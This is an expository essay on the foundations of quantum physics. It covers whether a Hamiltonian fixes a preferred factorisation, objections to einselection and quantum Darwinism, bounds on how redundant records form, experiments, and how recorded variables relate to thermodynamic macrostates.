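Cotler, Penington and Ranard studied this idea in 2019. According to the summary in *Wave packets from the spectrum* (2026), a k-local factorisation of a Hamiltonian, with k much smaller than the number of subsystems, is essentially unique if it exists, but most Hamiltonians have none. Such factorisations are rare because local Hamiltonians have too few adjustable coefficients. For ten qubits, a Hamiltonian with terms on single qubits and pairs has 30 + 405 = 435 coefficients, too few to reproduce an arbitrary list of 1,024 energy levels. If our world's Hamiltonian has a local factorisation, that is a substantial fact about the world's laws rather than anyone's choice.

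The search for preferred parts is known as quantum mereology, after the branch of philosophy that studies parts and wholes. Carroll and Singh's *Quantum Mereology* (2020) starts with only a Hilbert space, a Hamiltonian and a state, and looks for the division whose subsystems behave most classically. Because this criterion may give more than one answer, Adil, Rudolph and colleagues hold one Hamiltonian fixed in *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds* (2024) and search for factorisations, possibly several, that each allow a quasiclassical description.

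### Stoica's argument against a unique answer

Stoica argues that no such search can succeed if it uses only the Hamiltonian and the state. The argument begins with a rule that takes the Hamiltonian alone and returns a factorisation. A transformation that preserves the Hamiltonian does not change the rule's input, so it cannot change the output either. For ten qubits, the transformations that preserve the Hamiltonian have at least 1,024 parameters, while those that preserve a given factorisation have only 31. Most transformations that preserve the Hamiltonian therefore turn the selected factorisation into a different one that satisfies the rule equally well.

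This seems to contradict the 2019 result, but Stoica thinks people have misread it. On his account, Cotler, Penington and Ranard proved that the local *form* of the Hamiltonian is unique, meaning the kinds of terms it contains and their strengths. Many different factorisations give it that form, just as triangles in different places can have the same sides and angles.

Adding the state as an input doesn't help, because time evolution turns today's state into tomorrow's while leaving the Hamiltonian unchanged. A rule that uses only the Hamiltonian and the state must therefore yield today's factorisation evolved along with the state when it is applied tomorrow. Relative to that factorisation, the state is exactly as entangled tomorrow as it is today. A system that starts out unentangled with its environment would stay unentangled and never decohere.

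To let entanglement change, one could keep the factorisation selected at one moment, but nothing in the rule favours that moment. One could also add inputs that vary over time exactly as needed to keep the factorisation fixed. Stoica considers both roundabout ways of choosing the factorisation by hand. His earlier paper, *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021), makes the argument for anything whose relation to the state can change, including three-dimensional space and the pointer basis.

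Antoine Soulas, Guilherme Franzmann and Andrea Di Biagio dispute this in *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* (Soulas 2025), and Stoica describes their construction in detail. If no two energy levels coincide and the state |ψ⟩ has some component at every level, applying a suitable polynomial in the Hamiltonian to |ψ⟩ can produce any other vector. The polynomials therefore label every vector without an arbitrary basis. Soulas and his co-authors then specify how much entropy each subsystem should have for each labelled vector, and at most one factorisation matches all these entropies.

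Stoica accepts that the result is unique but objects that the list of entropies already contains the factorisation. Almost any list written down without a factorisation in mind would be inconsistent. He compares the method to deriving the electron's mass after stipulating it. Soulas and his co-authors also take a relational view, on which two factorisations differ only if some surrounding structure distinguishes them. This somewhat weakens the argument from time, since carrying both the state and the factorisation forward might only change which moment we call "now". But shifts in time are only one of the 1,024 or more parameters. The others can make the same state vector describe different histories under the same laws, and those differences are harder to dismiss as relabelling.

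Stoica's argument seems sound against anyone who wants to derive everything from a bare Hamiltonian and state vector. It is weaker against decoherence theory as physicists practise it, because ordinary quantum theory also specifies which observables belong to which particle or place. Zanardi and colleagues showed in 2004 that this is enough to fix a factorisation. Gell-Mann and Hartle's cells and Riedel's sites rely on the same information. They assume space, which is a much smaller assumption than stones and pointers, though Riedel also needs his unexplained length scale. *Causality from the spectrum* (2026) still pursues the larger ambition. It maintains that the division into places can emerge from the Hamiltonian's energy levels, and tries to derive causal order in a similar way.

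A fixed factorisation doesn't determine the pointer states either, because they also depend on the interaction. Filatov and Auzinsh argue that some environments would drive large objects *towards* superpositions of different positions. Schlosshauer had already given the natural answer in 2004: the forces that actually exist favour position and charge, so the preferred states follow from physical law, without reference to an observer. The form of the interaction is assumed, as is every other law of physics.

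### Independent environments at the start

In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann tried to prove, in his H-theorem, that the entropy of a gas can only increase. Josef Loschmidt objected that one can't derive a one-way process from laws that work equally well in reverse. Boltzmann had introduced the direction of time by assuming that molecules about to collide are uncorrelated, an assumption physicists call molecular chaos.

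Kastner makes the same charge against einselection. Her example is a model of Zurek's from 1982, in which a qubit interacts with n environment spins. Spin j has amplitudes αⱼ and βⱼ for its two basic states and couples to the qubit with strength gⱼ. After a time t, the interaction has multiplied the qubit's interference entries by

z(t) = Π [cos 2gⱼt + i(|αⱼ|² − |βⱼ|²) sin 2gⱼt],

where Π means the product over all the spins. When n is large, z quickly becomes tiny and stays so for a very long time, provided that the initial states and couplings are random. Kastner replies that in a universe with a single wavefunction that never collapses, everything is always entangled with everything else, and nothing entitles physicists to independent spins with random phases. In her view they have assumed an environment that is already classical.

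The formula supports only part of this. It contains the squared sizes of αⱼ and βⱼ but not their phases, so random phases make no difference in this model. The spread of couplings does matter, because if every gⱼ is the same and both basic states are equally likely, z is cosⁿ(2gt) and the interference returns in full at regular intervals. If the couplings have no simple ratios to one another, the typical size of z for 100 spins is about 10^(−15). Correlations in the environment can matter too. If the spins start in an equal superposition of all being in the first state and all being in the second, z is a single cosine, and the interference keeps returning however many spins there are. Some condition on the initial state is therefore necessary, as Kastner says, but it is weaker than the one she attacks.

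Defenders can reply that all irreversible physics needs an initial condition of this kind. Boltzmann's conclusion survives if the universe began in a state of low entropy, and decoherence could rest on the same assumption. Kastner anticipates this reply and rejects it, arguing that the initial condition is just one universal wavefunction, which leaves no room for a special one. But the parts of a single wavefunction can be strongly entangled or not entangled at all, so an early universe with little entanglement between its parts would be special in the required sense. This response assumes that the universe is already divided into parts, so Kastner's objection is only as strong as the objection about factorisation.

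In a letter to *Physics Today* titled *Classical selection and quantum Darwinism*, Kastner (2015) directed readers to published rebuttals of Zurek's claims, and Zurek (2015) replied under the same title. He argued that decoherence requires only an outflow of information, not random phases. Standard models often use environments in thermal equilibrium, for which the phases are not defined. An initial correlation between system and environment complicates the calculation, but the system still decoheres. He also argued that Boltzmann's problem was different, because uncertainty in a classical, isolated gas is only somebody's ignorance, whereas a single photon that escapes with information about Schrödinger's cat is enough to decohere the cat, and no observer can catch up with that photon.

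Simulations by Strasberg and colleagues support Zurek on decoherence, because histories of slow, coarse variables decohered even when the system started in a random equilibrium state. Redundant records have stricter requirements, though, and Zurek himself says quantum Darwinism is impossible in a completely equilibrated environment, whose parts can't store information. Sunlight, by contrast, can carry records because the Sun is a localised source.

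Kastner adds that experiments can't justify the derivation. In experiments like the one in Paris, a microwave field loses its interference at the predicted rate, but the physicists treat the field as already separate from its surroundings. This is correct, so such experiments can test how fast decoherence happens for a given division into system and environment, but they can't show where the division comes from.

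### Two pointers that both read 5

Suppose two observers, each with one fragment of the environment, both read "5" on their instruments. Fields (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism requires an extra-theoretical assumption of encoding redundancy*, asks how they could know that both readings are records of the same object. A technician might be calibrating the second instrument and have happened to choose 5. The observers could trace the wires back towards the source, treating more and more of the environment as part of their apparatus. But eventually they would have to interact with the object itself, which disturbs it and can destroy the redundancy they wanted to demonstrate. Fields concludes that they can only assume redundancy, based on everyday experience with lasting objects, and that this makes the explanation of the everyday world circular.

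A second paper, *Classical system boundaries cannot be determined within quantum Darwinism* (Fields, 2010), argues that observers who are given a factorisation into system and environment still can't calculate the pointer states. If they know only that the system is one mole of gold atoms and the environment is visible light, they can't tell whether the gold is a solid block or a dispersed gas, and the pointer states differ between the two. They also need to know the system's state, its internal forces, its detailed coupling to the light, or a boundary in space that encloses it. In practice physicists use a boundary, as when they model a dust grain by giving it a mass, an electrical permittivity and a centre of mass. But a sharp boundary is a classical notion, and relying on one breaks the rule that observers should need no prior knowledge or agreement.

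These arguments show more about what observers can prove than about the records. Fields doesn't challenge the mathematics of redundancy. The physical state determines whether many fragments carry information about the gold, even if no one can verify that they do. The state of the atoms and the forces among them also determine whether the gold is a block or a gas. Fields accepts that this information is purely quantum mechanical, but objects that someone who has only fragments of the environment can't obtain it.

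Observers can also gather good evidence short of proof. If two cameras film repeated coin tosses and agree 20 times in a row, they are probably not filming two independent coins, which would match 20 times in a row only about once in a million trials. Two coins that somehow always landed alike would still fool the observers. Inferring a common cause ordinarily carries this risk, and a theory of why records exist need not remove it. One can also avoid the question of which object the records concern, as Riedel does when he defines records by agreement between regions of space.

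Zurek replies that what counts as a system depends on the interactions that hold it together. Molecules would fall apart if the forces between atoms weakened. He also sees no reason to make the definition of a system part of the measurement problem, since Schrödinger's cat is obviously distinct from the nucleus whose decay would kill it. He had already pointed out in *Quantum Darwinism and Envariance* that the problem doesn't arise in a universe without parts, so he argues that a solution may assume that parts exist.

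This is a good answer for the measurement problem, but it doesn't carry over to macrostates. One can ask how to partition the states of a gas without mentioning an apparatus or an environment. An answer that divides the world into system and environment therefore adds an assumption, which needs its own justification.

### Agreement and objectivity

An answer that many observers can find may still not be objective. Le and Olaya-Castro concede in their 2018 Letter that their definition could be read as intersubjectivity "rather than objectivity per se", and set the debate aside because their aim is to determine when the definition holds. Constellations show the difference. Everyone on Earth can check independently that the stars of Orion form a figure, and the starlight contains enormous numbers of records of it. But the stars lie at very different distances, so observers elsewhere in the galaxy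 would not see the figure.

*On the Ollivier-Poulin-Zurek definition of objectivity* goes further, arguing that the laws single out no division of the universe, because the total Hamiltonian is the same under every division, and that communities of observers impose classicality on the world by comparing reports. The work on local Hamiltonians weakens the claim that the laws single out no division, because only some divisions make the Hamiltonian's terms local, even though the total is the same.

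Zurek holds that large objects acquire "objective existence" through the many copies of information about them in the environment. The case for this is stronger than the word "intersubjectivity" suggests, because the copies exist whether or not observers do. But even if many observers could agree on a description, it takes a further argument to show that nature privileges that description over others.

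### Records as a sign of emergence

One such argument, from the philosophy of physics, is in Mason's *Quantum Darwinism: Redundant Records of Emergence*, which compares two standards for saying that a classical world has emerged. Philosophers usually apply a dynamical standard, under which classical behaviour emerges when classical equations predict a system well enough that the remaining quantum details no longer matter. Franklin (2023) identifies decoherence as the mechanism. Quantum Darwinism instead applies an informational standard, which requires that many observers can learn the system's state from its environment.

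To connect them, Mason defines a record as a correlation with a past event that is robust against noise, meaning any contribution that makes no relevant difference. A footprint in mud is a record because it stands out from the surrounding dents, and even part of it is enough to identify a boot. A small enough piece is just another dent, although the same boot made it. A mark therefore becomes informative only together with many others like it, so redundancy does more than provide spare copies.

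Mason then describes a case of decoherence without records. An atom is in a superposition of two positions, and a single photon of suitable wavelength scatters off it. The atom's reduced state loses nearly all its interference, which many philosophers take as the sign of classical behaviour. But the photon could interact with the atom again and restore the interference. The photon also isn't a record of position, because two entangled systems on their own are correlated in many bases at once, as with the Bell pair. With many photons, both problems disappear. The others decohere even the combined state of the atom and any one photon, so losing or recovering that photon changes almost nothing.

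Both standards thus require what Mason calls screening off, meaning that once one knows certain higher-level facts, the other details become irrelevant. Loss of interference is necessary for a classical world but not sufficient. Redundant records are sufficient, but a system can still behave classically when a very noisy environment scrambles them.

This partly answers the worry about intersubjectivity. If records form only where the details really are irrelevant, then observers agree because of how the world behaves independently of observers. But Mason notes that what is screened off depends not only on locality but also on which variables one is interested in. The microwave background is a record of the early universe only for someone who follows those photons and ignores the rest of the light in the sky.

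### Which sense of "objective" is at risk

The factorisation argument casts doubt on the claim that the description involves no choice, as the set-selection problem does for histories. If the physics doesn't determine the parts, someone has to choose them. Locality removes most of that freedom, but using it means taking space as given. The argument doesn't make the results depend on anyone's knowledge, because choosing the parts also fixes the entanglement between them.

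Kastner's argument does not by itself undermine any of the three senses. An environment with few initial correlations is part of the physical state, so a description that relies on it can still be choice-free. Her argument does refute the stronger claim that the laws alone produce a classical world from any initial state.

Fields's arguments against intersubjectivity show that observers can't reach a justified consensus without any prior assumptions, though modest assumptions about space and lasting objects seem to be enough. The distinction between agreement and objectivity doesn't undermine intersubjectivity, but it blocks the inference from intersubjectivity to a choice-free description. None of the four arguments undermines knowledge-independence.

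## How often redundant records form

Quantum Darwinism can explain agreement among observers only where the environment holds many copies of the same information. Blume-Kohout and Zurek found almost no such copies in states picked at random, so the copies around us need an explanation. Part of the explanation is that almost any interaction limits most observers to information about the same measurement, if the system is small enough and the environment has enough parts. How much they can learn about its result depends on the environment's type and initial state, and on how long the interaction has lasted.

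### One measurement for almost every fragment

Brandão, Piani and Horodecki (2013), in *Generic emergence of classical features in quantum Darwinism*, divide objectivity into two parts. Objectivity of observables means that people who read different fragments can learn only about the same measurement on the system. Objectivity of outcomes means that they do learn its result and agree on it. Brandão and colleagues prove that the first holds for any interaction and point out that the second often fails.

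Suppose that a system A has a state space of dimension d and starts out uncorrelated with an environment of n fragments. The whole then evolves in any way at all. Compare what happens to one fragment with a simpler process, in which someone measures A, gets a result k and prepares the fragment in a state that depends on k. Whoever holds that fragment can learn nothing about A except k, and perhaps not even k if the prepared states are hard to tell apart. By the theorem, there is a single measurement on A for which the simpler process imitates the real one, for all but a fraction η of the fragments, with an error of at most

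(3d²/η) (ln d / n)^(1/3).

The error is 0 if no experiment can distinguish the two processes and 2 if a single trial always can. The prepared states may vary from fragment to fragment, but the measurement on A is the same for all.

Roughly speaking, the theorem holds because a small system has little information to spread. The results carry at most log₂ d bits about A, however many fragments one measures. If one measures the fragments one at a time, most therefore add almost nothing. Eventually the earlier results account for nearly everything a typical further fragment could reveal, and together those results amount to one measurement on A.

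For a qubit and an environment of 10^15 fragments, the error is at most about 0.01 for 99% of the fragments. Someone trying to tell the two processes apart in one trial would then be right at most 50.3% of the time. Larger systems need far more fragments, because the required number grows as d⁶. For a qubit, the bound limits the error for 90% of the fragments only once there are about 150,000 of them. Ten qubits need about 3 × 10^22 fragments, and a hundred qubits need about 10^186, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe.

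Better mathematics might reduce these numbers but can't remove their dependence on d. If A consists of n parts and each part passes intact to a different fragment, each observer receives full quantum information about a different part, and no single measurement covers them all. The theorem is therefore of little direct use for a macroscopic object with all its internal states. One could apply it to just two states of the object, such as two positions of a dust grain, but someone would have to choose those states first.

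### The quantum Markov blanket

Qi and Ranard (2020) show in *Emergent classicality in general multipartite states and channels* that the exceptions lie within a region whose size stays fixed as the environment grows. Outside that region, any information that local observers can get about the system comes, approximately, from one fixed measurement. In the theorem of Brandão and colleagues, the exceptions are instead a fraction of the fragments, so a larger environment can contain more of them.

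Qi and Ranard call the exceptional region a quantum Markov blanket. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that contains all the information the remaining variables hold about the one of interest. *Emergence of Objectivity for Quantum Many-Body Systems* (2022) explains that measuring the quantum version extracts all the relevant information, so further observations elsewhere add nothing. Qi and Ranard trace the restriction to the monogamy of entanglement, the rule that a system can't be highly entangled with many others at once.

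A simple example shows why the theorem has to exclude some region. Suppose a qubit swaps its state with one of a thousand environment qubits and does not interact with the rest. That one environment qubit, the blanket, now holds the complete quantum state, including any superposition. The other 999 carry no information about that state, but they still satisfy the theorem because a fragment with no information is consistent with any measurement whose result it does not record.

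The same problem is widespread. Brandão and colleagues consider an evolution picked at random from all possible ones. Afterwards, any fragment smaller than half the environment is in almost the same random state, whatever A's initial state. Objectivity of observables still holds, but observers of these fragments learn almost nothing about A. They conclude that objectivity of outcomes must come from the particular interactions found in nature, not from the basic rules of quantum mechanics.

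They do show that agreement follows once observers have good information. If each of t observers could guess the result with an error rate of at most ε, then, under the conditions of the theorem, measurements exist for which all t observers get the same result with probability at least

1 − 6tε^(1/4).

This guarantee is weak in practice. It ensures that ten observers agree 90% of the time only if each is wrong less than about once in 100 billion trials. Ordinary records probably do much better than the bound, but the result shows that the argument depends on the fragments containing good information.

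### Systems with infinitely many states

The bound of Brandão and colleagues is useless when d is infinite, which excludes oscillators, light waves and, as *Decoherence, quantum Darwinism, and the generic emergence of our objective classical reality* (2018) notes, the position of an object. Knott, Tufarelli and colleagues (2018), in *Generic emergence of objectivity of observables in infinite dimensions*, replace the limit on dimension with a limit on energy. If the system contains at most n̄ quanta of energy on average and the environment has N fragments, the error is at most about

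(6.06/η) (n̄⁷/N)^(1/17).

The bound tends to zero as N grows, but extremely slowly. For an average of one quantum and 99% of the fragments, even a numerically improved version is still about 0.1 when N is 10^60.

Under the stronger assumption that the probability of finding the system at high energy falls off exponentially, the bound is much tighter, and the error shrinks almost as fast as N^(−1/3). This assumption holds for, for example, Gaussian states with a limit on their energy, including the coherent states that the predictability sieve selects. Under the same conditions as before, the bound is about 0.0005 when N is 10^29.

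Knott and colleagues suggest that their bounds may be too loose, but they also allow that objectivity of observables could really emerge this slowly unless the interactions have further structure, such as involving only one or two bodies at a time. *Refined diamond norm bounds on the emergence of objectivity of observables* (2020) sets a lower limit on the error for one model, in which the system leaks energy into the environment. In that model, the error can't shrink faster than about 1/N. Particular systems may therefore still do much better than the general bounds guarantee.

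### Records in scattered light

People learn most of what they know about their surroundings through light, as Zurek points out, so light is the obvious place to look for natural records. Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculate how much information scattered photons carry about a small sphere in a superposition of two positions. In their model, light from a hot, distant source reaches the sphere from one direction, and the sphere is too heavy to recoil. They also assume that the wavelengths are much longer than both the sphere and the distance between its two positions, so a single photon carries very little information about the sphere's position.

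The sphere's interference terms shrink exponentially, with a decoherence time τ_D. Once a time t much longer than τ_D has passed, a fraction f of the photons, less than half, supplies

I(S:F) ≈ ln 2 − ½e^(−ft/τ_D),

where ln 2 is the whole of the available information, one bit. Setting the shortfall equal to the tolerated deficit δ gives the redundancy

R_δ ≈ (t/τ_D) / ln[1/(2δ ln 2)].

For δ = 0.1 the logarithm is about 2, so scattering steadily produces a new record roughly every two decoherence times. Photons that have left the sphere hardly interact with one another, so they keep their records as they travel.

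Riedel and Zurek estimate that a dust grain 1 μm across leaves about 100 million records of its position after one microsecond of sunlight. This is probably far too many, because a record takes at least one photon and only about 5,000 photons strike the grain in that time, given that sunlight above the atmosphere delivers roughly 6 × 10^21 photons per square metre per second. The formula applies only when the wavelength is much longer than the grain, which is not true of sunlight here, and outside that range it greatly overestimates how much light the grain scatters. But 5,000 photons a microsecond add up to 100 million in a fiftieth of a second, so the redundancy still becomes enormous almost at once if the grain's two possible positions are far enough apart for single photons to distinguish them.

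*Redundant Records of the Past* (2026) questions whether quantum Darwinism alone explains the redundancy of records. A macroscopic object in one definite place already reflects light, by ordinary geometric optics, in a way that shows many people where it is. The paper therefore attributes the total redundancy to both the copying that quantum Darwinism describes and the object's large scale. A calculation for a tiny sphere in a superposition isolates the copying, while looking at a chair involves both mechanisms.

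### Environments that start out hot or mixed

Whether redundant records form depends on the direction of the light. If light of the same brightness arrives from every direction, the sphere still decoheres, but Riedel and Zurek find that no redundant records form. A scattered photon carries information about the sphere in its direction of travel. When photons already travel in random directions, scattering only replaces one random direction with another.

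A few qubits show the same effect. Suppose each environment qubit flips if the system is 1 and stays the same if the system is 0. If all of them start as 0, one qubit gives a perfect record. If each has a 10% chance of starting as 1 instead, one qubit is right 90% of the time and supplies 0.53 bits. Four qubits supply 0.92 bits, so with δ = 0.1 each record needs four qubits and the redundancy falls to a quarter of its former value. If each qubit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, nobody can tell whether it has flipped, and reading more qubits doesn't help.

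Riedel and Zurek (2011), in *Redundant Information from Thermal Illumination*, work out the cases in between for light from a glowing patch that covers part of the sky. The redundancy becomes

R_δ ≈ α(t/τ_D) / ln[1/(2δ ln 2)],

where α, the receptivity of the environment, lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of the informative scattering that sends photons out of the bright part of the sky into directions that were dark. If scattering in every direction were equally informative, a patch covering half the sky would have α = ½ and would produce records at half the rate at which one would expect them from decoherence alone. The Sun covers only about five millionths of the sky, so for sunlight α is very close to 1.

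Partial disorder therefore slows record formation but doesn't stop it, which agrees with earlier calculations for spins that start in mixed states. Riedel and Zurek consider perfectly uniform light very unnatural. They are right about lamps, sunshine and daylight, but the light inside an oven or in deep space is close to uniform. Perfectly uniform background radiation would decohere the 10 μm dust grain discussed earlier without leaving any redundant records. The real background radiation is slightly uneven, so it might leave some. One therefore can't reliably infer redundancy from decoherence without also knowing the state of the environment.

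### Environments whose parts interact

Photons are unusual in that they hardly interact with one another. Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak (2012), in *The rise and fall of redundancy in decoherence and quantum Darwinism*, simulate a qubit that interacts with 16 environment spins, which also interact weakly among themselves. The coupling strengths are random, typically 0.1 between the qubit and an environment spin and 0.001 between two environment spins. Time is in the corresponding units, with ħ = 1.

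| Time | State of the system and environment | What a small fragment reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Hardly correlated | Very little |
| 2 | System has largely decohered | Still little |
| 10 | Each spin holds a good record | Nearly everything |
| 150 | Spins are mixing their records | Less and less |
| 500 | Close to equilibrium | Almost nothing |

Decoherence happens before redundant records form because it depends on the combined effect of all the spins, whereas redundancy requires a few spins to be informative on their own. In an environment of N spins, decoherence takes a time proportional to 1/√N, but the time an individual spin takes to form a good record doesn't depend on N. For some time after decoherence, the system has no visible interference, but an observer with a small fragment of the environment could not find out its state.

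The records later disappear, although the environment as a whole loses no information. Interactions among the spins move the information out of individual spins and into correlations between them, just as the parity of a random string of bits can't be inferred from any one bit. Eventually an observer has to capture almost half the spins to learn anything. The redundancy is then about 2, as it is for nearly every state picked at random. Riedel and colleagues prove that the model ends up this way for large environments, apart from exponentially rare fluctuations.

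In models like this one, where every spin interacts with every other, mixing also begins sooner in a larger environment. A rough estimate from the model's formulas suggests that, however many spins there are, redundancy can't rise much above the square of the ratio between the two coupling strengths, which is about 10,000 here. Real environments in which each part affects only its neighbours might allow more redundancy.

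According to Riedel and colleagues, scattered photons redundantly record the position of a large molecule, but a dense nitrogen gas doesn't do the same for a single argon atom inside it. Joos and Zeh found that air destroys superpositions of sugar's left- and right-handed forms. However, the air may well scramble any record its molecules carry away. The interaction would still select handedness as the stable property, but an observer would probably have to learn a particular molecule's handedness some other way.

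Relaxation thus eventually destroys redundancy, at least about the system's present state. The next section discusses the difficulty this creates for using records to define thermodynamic macrostates. *Redundant Records of the Past* reports that in many models redundancy about past events lasts forever, even though the redundancy of quantum Darwinism is only temporary.

### Copies that are imperfect or indirect

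Most models assume that every part of the environment makes an equally good copy. *Environment Alignment and Redundant Record Formation in Imperfect-CNOT Quantum Darwinism* (Lasek and Horodecki, 2026) relaxes this assumption in simulations with up to 24 environment qubits. These qubits interact with the system at random strengths but not with one another. When the system is in state 1, it rotates each environment qubit about a fixed axis. The quality of the resulting record depends on the angle between that axis and the qubit's initial direction.

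For example, one such interaction reverses the sign of |1⟩ and leaves |0⟩ unchanged. An environment qubit that starts as |+⟩ turns into |−⟩ and becomes a perfect record. A qubit that starts as |0⟩ doesn't change, so it records nothing. The strength of an interaction alone therefore doesn't determine how much information it transfers. Lasek and Horodecki find that making the interaction less like an ideal copying operation, or adding a magnetic field that acts on the environment qubits, can improve the records in some cases and spoil them in others.

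The usual way of counting redundant records has a weakness. The redundancy R_δ relies on the average information in fragments of a given size. If 95% of the fragments held the full bit and 5% held nothing, the average would be 0.95 bits and would pass a threshold of 0.9, even though one observer in twenty would learn nothing. Lasek and Horodecki therefore ask how large fragments must be for most of them to pass the threshold individually, and find that they must be larger than the average suggests. Claims about how many observers could agree should use this stricter count.

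Errors matter more when the records share them. *Quantum Darwinism through apparatus-mediated environmental recording* (Tran, Tran and Ho, 2026) describes an environment that interacts only with an apparatus that has measured the system. Without noise, this arrangement gives observers exactly as much accessible information and redundancy as direct contact with the system would. If the apparatus has a 10% chance of flipping before the environment records it, all the environment qubits still agree, but 10% of the time they are all wrong. Even the whole environment then supplies only 0.53 bits about the system, whereas four records with independent 10% chances of error supply 0.92 bits.

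Observers in that situation could read separate fragments and agree on the results, so the property would appear objective. They would agree because the redundant records are of the apparatus and not the system. Spectrum broadcast structure requires the records to be independent, but this doesn't rule the case out if the apparatus is taken to be the recorded object, since the records really are independent once its state is known. This makes precise the warning that observers can agree about a property the system doesn't have.

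Torvinen, Keski-Vakkuri and Pranzini (2026), in *Quantum Darwinism and the quality of Petz recovery*, ask how an observer would reconstruct the system's state from a fragment. They use the Petz recovery map, a standard procedure for undoing a noisy process as far as possible, and compare the reconstructed state with the original using the fidelity, which is 1 when the two are the same. As the fragment grows, the fidelity rises and then levels off, much as mutual information does.

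The fidelity reached depends on the initial state. If the records are perfect, the procedure recovers the probabilities of 0 and 1 exactly but loses any superposition. A short calculation then gives a fidelity of 1 for a system that started as |0⟩ and about 0.71 for one that started as |+⟩. But Torvinen and colleagues find that fidelity can be high even when the system has become neither classical nor objective. One example is the qubit that swapped its state with a single environment qubit, since whoever holds the fragment containing that environment qubit can recover the whole state and nobody else can recover any of it.

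### Experiments with photons, diamond and superconducting circuits

Physicists have looked for redundant records in several kinds of small quantum device. In 2018 Mauro Paternostro and his colleagues reported a signature of quantum Darwinism in photonic cluster states, a family of entangled states of light. In 2019 Jian-Wei Pan's group used a six-photon simulator. One photon has to serve as the system, which leaves at most five for the environment. Lasek and Horodecki count this experiment and later ones on superconducting and trapped-ion devices among those that have observed the expected signatures of redundant recording.

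*Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits* (2025) also separated the mutual information in each fragment into discord and the part that observers can use. Measuring only the total can't rule out a plateau made up largely of discord.

In such small environments, redundancy is not much higher when records form than when they don't. Five perfect records give a redundancy of 5, whereas a typical random state, which has no useful records, gives about 2. An experiment with a handful of photons can distinguish these two values, but it can't show the steady growth in redundancy over many orders of magnitude that the theory predicts for light.

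Redundant records in a prepared circuit also provide no evidence that the interactions in a gas, a liquid or a living cell make copies of the same kind. The experimenters choose which qubit is the system, which qubits are the environment and which operations connect them, and they choose operations that copy a particular observable. If redundant records then appear, this confirms that quantum mechanics correctly predicts how information spreads under those operations, and that noise in real devices is low enough for the information to survive. This was worth checking, but few physicists would have expected a different result.

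The 2019 experiment with a nitrogen-vacancy centre, a defect in diamond whose electron spin interacts with the nuclear spins around it, comes closer to a natural environment. The nuclei are part of the crystal, and their couplings to the defect depend on their positions. Tran and colleagues cite the experiment as a test of whether such nuclei store and distribute information about the centre. Experimenters still need carefully designed pulses to control and read the nuclei, so they have access to records that no ordinary observer would come across.

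For light, the argument can also rely on experiments, cited by Riedel and Zurek, that confirm how fast collisions destroy interference. For light from a small source, their calculation directly connects that rate to the rate at which records form. Everyday photography supports the same conclusion. Nobody has comparable evidence for environments whose parts interact strongly, where theory predicts that records are short-lived or absent.

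## Whether recorded variables are thermodynamic macrostates

Calculating an entropy requires a partition of the system's states. Decoherence, predictability and redundant records each narrow the choice of partition, but none of them determines it. Scattered light records where a dust grain is, and conservation laws make the motion of a fluid predictable, but two partitions of the fluid's states can both be fully classical and still give very different entropies.

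### Why decoherence doesn't choose between classical partitions

If a set of histories decoheres, every coarser version of it does too, because the overlap between two merged histories is a sum of overlaps between the original ones, which are all zero. A finer version may fail to decohere, as Gell-Mann and Hartle note, so decoherence limits only how fine a description can be.

Suppose the surroundings of the four-particle box register how many red and how many blue particles are on the left. The nine possible combinations decohere from one another. There are 21,147 ways to partition them into groups, including keeping all nine separate and merging them all, and every resulting partition decoheres. One of these partitions counts particles regardless of colour. Another is the perverse "Is it LLRR?", because LLRR is the only arrangement with two red particles and no blue ones on the left. These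 two partitions give LLLL very different entropies.

Decoherence does exclude an alternative such as the superposition of LLLL and RRRR, because the surroundings would quickly turn it into a mixture of the two. This removes the extra freedom that quantum mechanics gives in choosing how to describe a system, but leaves the freedom that classical physics already allowed.

Entropy also refers to a single moment, but the decoherence condition doesn't restrict descriptions of a single moment. When histories contain only one time, the alternatives correspond to orthogonal states, so even the finest possible set of them decoheres.

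Anyone who uses the fluid description must also choose the width of the cells and the ranges for sorting the values. The choice of ranges hardly affects the entropy. A litre of air contains a million cells 1 mm wide, each with five quantities (energy, particle number and three components of momentum). Halving every range typically lowers the entropy by no more than about 5 × 10^6 × ln 2, or 3.5 million, out of a total of about 6 × 10^23.

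The width of the cells can matter much more. Suppose the density of the air ripples by 10% above and below its average, with a wavelength of 0.1 mm. Cells 1 mm wide average the ripple away, but cells 0.01 mm wide resolve it, which lowers the entropy by about 0.0025 per molecule, or 6 × 10^19 in total.

### How far predictability narrows the choice

The present values of most variables aren't enough to predict their future values, which also depend on details the variables leave out. The hydrodynamic variables are an exception because the details they leave out are usually as random as the local densities allow, so predictions don't require those details.

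To see what this requirement excludes, suppose that one particle in the four-particle box, picked at random, changes sides at each step. If k particles are on the left, the chance that the next count is k − 1 is k/4, whichever particles they are. The count therefore has a closed equation, one that needs no further information about the arrangement. The separate counts of red and blue particles have one too.

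If the answer to "Is it LLRR?" is now no, the chance that it will be yes after the next step is ¼ from LLLR but 0 from LLLL. Someone who knows only the answer therefore can't calculate that chance without assuming something about the arrangement.

Requiring predictability thus eliminates the perverse partition but keeps both sensible ones. It also keeps a useless one, which records only whether the number on the left is even or odd. Each step switches this between even and odd, so it is perfectly predictable, but every arrangement has entropy ln 8, which means the entropy never changes.

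For a real fluid, the cells can be neither too small nor too large if their behaviour is to be predictable. Very small cells contain too few molecules. In air at room temperature, a cube about 74 nanometres wide contains 10^4 molecules, so their number fluctuates randomly by about 1%. That width is also close to the distance a molecule travels between collisions, and a much narrower cell can't reach its own equilibrium.

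Very large cells reach equilibrium too slowly. Heat takes roughly 0.05 seconds to diffuse across 1 mm of still air and about 14 hours to diffuse across a metre. A description of changes that take a second can therefore use cells a few millimetres wide at most. The equations of fluids work throughout the remaining range of widths, which spans a factor of more than 10^4.

Gell-Mann and Hartle would remove the remaining freedom by taking the finest description that is still decoherent and predictable. But predictability fails gradually as the cells shrink, so this rule doesn't fix their size. Cells can be 74 nanometres wide if fluctuations of 1% are tolerable, but must be about 340 nanometres wide if the limit is 0.1%.

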